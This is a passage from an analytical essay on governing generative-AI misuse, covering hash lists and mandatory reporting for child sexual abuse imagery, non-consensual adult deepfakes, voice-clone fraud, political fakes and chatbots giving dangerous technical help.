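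Software made nearly all of X's suspensions for child sexual exploitation in late 2024 and none of those for non-consensual nudity. Hash lists, which store digital fingerprints of known abuse images, helped a researcher find such images in LAION-5B, the public image collection behind early Stable Diffusion models. Its maintainers released a cleaned version in August 2024, but models trained on the old one remain in use. Nobody could have run an equally reliable check for non-consensual images of adults, because no comparable verified list exists.

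Mandatory reporting also produces data on attempts to generate child sexual abuse material. Medeiros and colleagues note that NCMEC received over 30,000 reports in 2025 of people trying to do this by uploading images or typing requests. Nobody collects a similar count of attempts to undress adults with AI.

The system has not stopped people making new images. Reports to NCMEC that involved generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, though some of that rise may reflect better reporting, and the total includes grooming guides as well as images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a UK charity that finds and removes abuse material, reported a 26,362% rise in photorealistic AI videos between 2024 and 2025. *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* (Gioino, 2026) appears to report the same finding. A percentage that large implies a very small number in 2024,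 but the number clearly rose. Hash lists miss new images here too, and companies cannot report an offender who runs an open model at home because they never see the requests.

If the whole system were copied for adults, companies would also have to guess which images lacked consent before reporting them. They might send a woman's intimate pictures to the authorities when she had decided not to involve them. Ding and Suresh criticise technical guidance that treats images of adults and children as one problem, because its methods mostly suit images of children. The verified list carries over best, if the person shown can confirm an image once and have every platform act on it.

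### Fraud, politics and dangerous instructions

Companies also rely on their own rules against other misuse of generative AI. Criminals clone a relative's or manager's voice and phone to ask for money, campaigns and pranksters fake footage of politicians, and people ask chatbots for help with weapons or malicious software. Four features affect how much of the experience with sexual deepfakes applies to these cases.

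| Misuse | Does the output show the harm? | Can a victim report it? | Do the same copies recur? | Does one company control the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Partly: nudity shows, missing consent does not | Yes, if she finds the image | Often, though new versions are easy to make | Only if the model is closed |
| Voice-clone fraud | No: the speech may sound ordinary | Usually after the money has gone | Rarely, because each call is new | Only if the model is closed |
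| Fake political media | Partly: a fake may be satire | Yes, if the person shown sees it | Often, as people share it | Only if the model is closed |
| Dangerous technical help | Sometimes: many answers have lawful uses | No, not before the harm | Rarely, because the answer stays in a private chat | Only if the model is closed |

Notice and takedown carries over best to political fakes, which spread publicly, so platforms can match copies once someone has identified them. But a politician may also report a genuine recording as a fake, so a platform that removed everything on request would let powerful people suppress evidence. Ding and Suresh argue that labels also suit political fakes, as well as voice cloning, because the harm depends on people believing the fake. A sexual deepfake still humiliates the person shown when everyone knows it is fake, and a study they cite found that labelling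 such videos as fictional did not make people think them less wrong.

Takedown does little against voice fraud, because the call is over before anyone can report it. The chain analysis is more useful here, since a bank can delay an unusual transfer and a phone company can block a number without judging whether a voice was synthetic. Consent is also easier to check for a voice than for a photograph, because a voice-cloning company can ask the speaker to record a new statement of permission.

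Preventing AI models from giving dangerous technical help depends almost entirely on the companies that run them, because no victim can complain in advance and there is no public copy of the answer to find. Outsiders could expose the failures of bans on sexual deepfakes by searching app stores, counting adverts and reporting test images. They can send test requests to a closed chatbot, but they can't see what it told other people, so most of the evidence would come from the company itself.

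The value of a partial barrier also depends on the kind of misuse. Suppose a rule stops 95 of every 100 people who would misuse a tool. If each of the 100 would have made a fake of a different classmate, the rule protects 95 people. If 99 were only curious about a weapon and one meant to build it, the rule prevents the attack only if it stops that one person, who has the most reason to keep trying.
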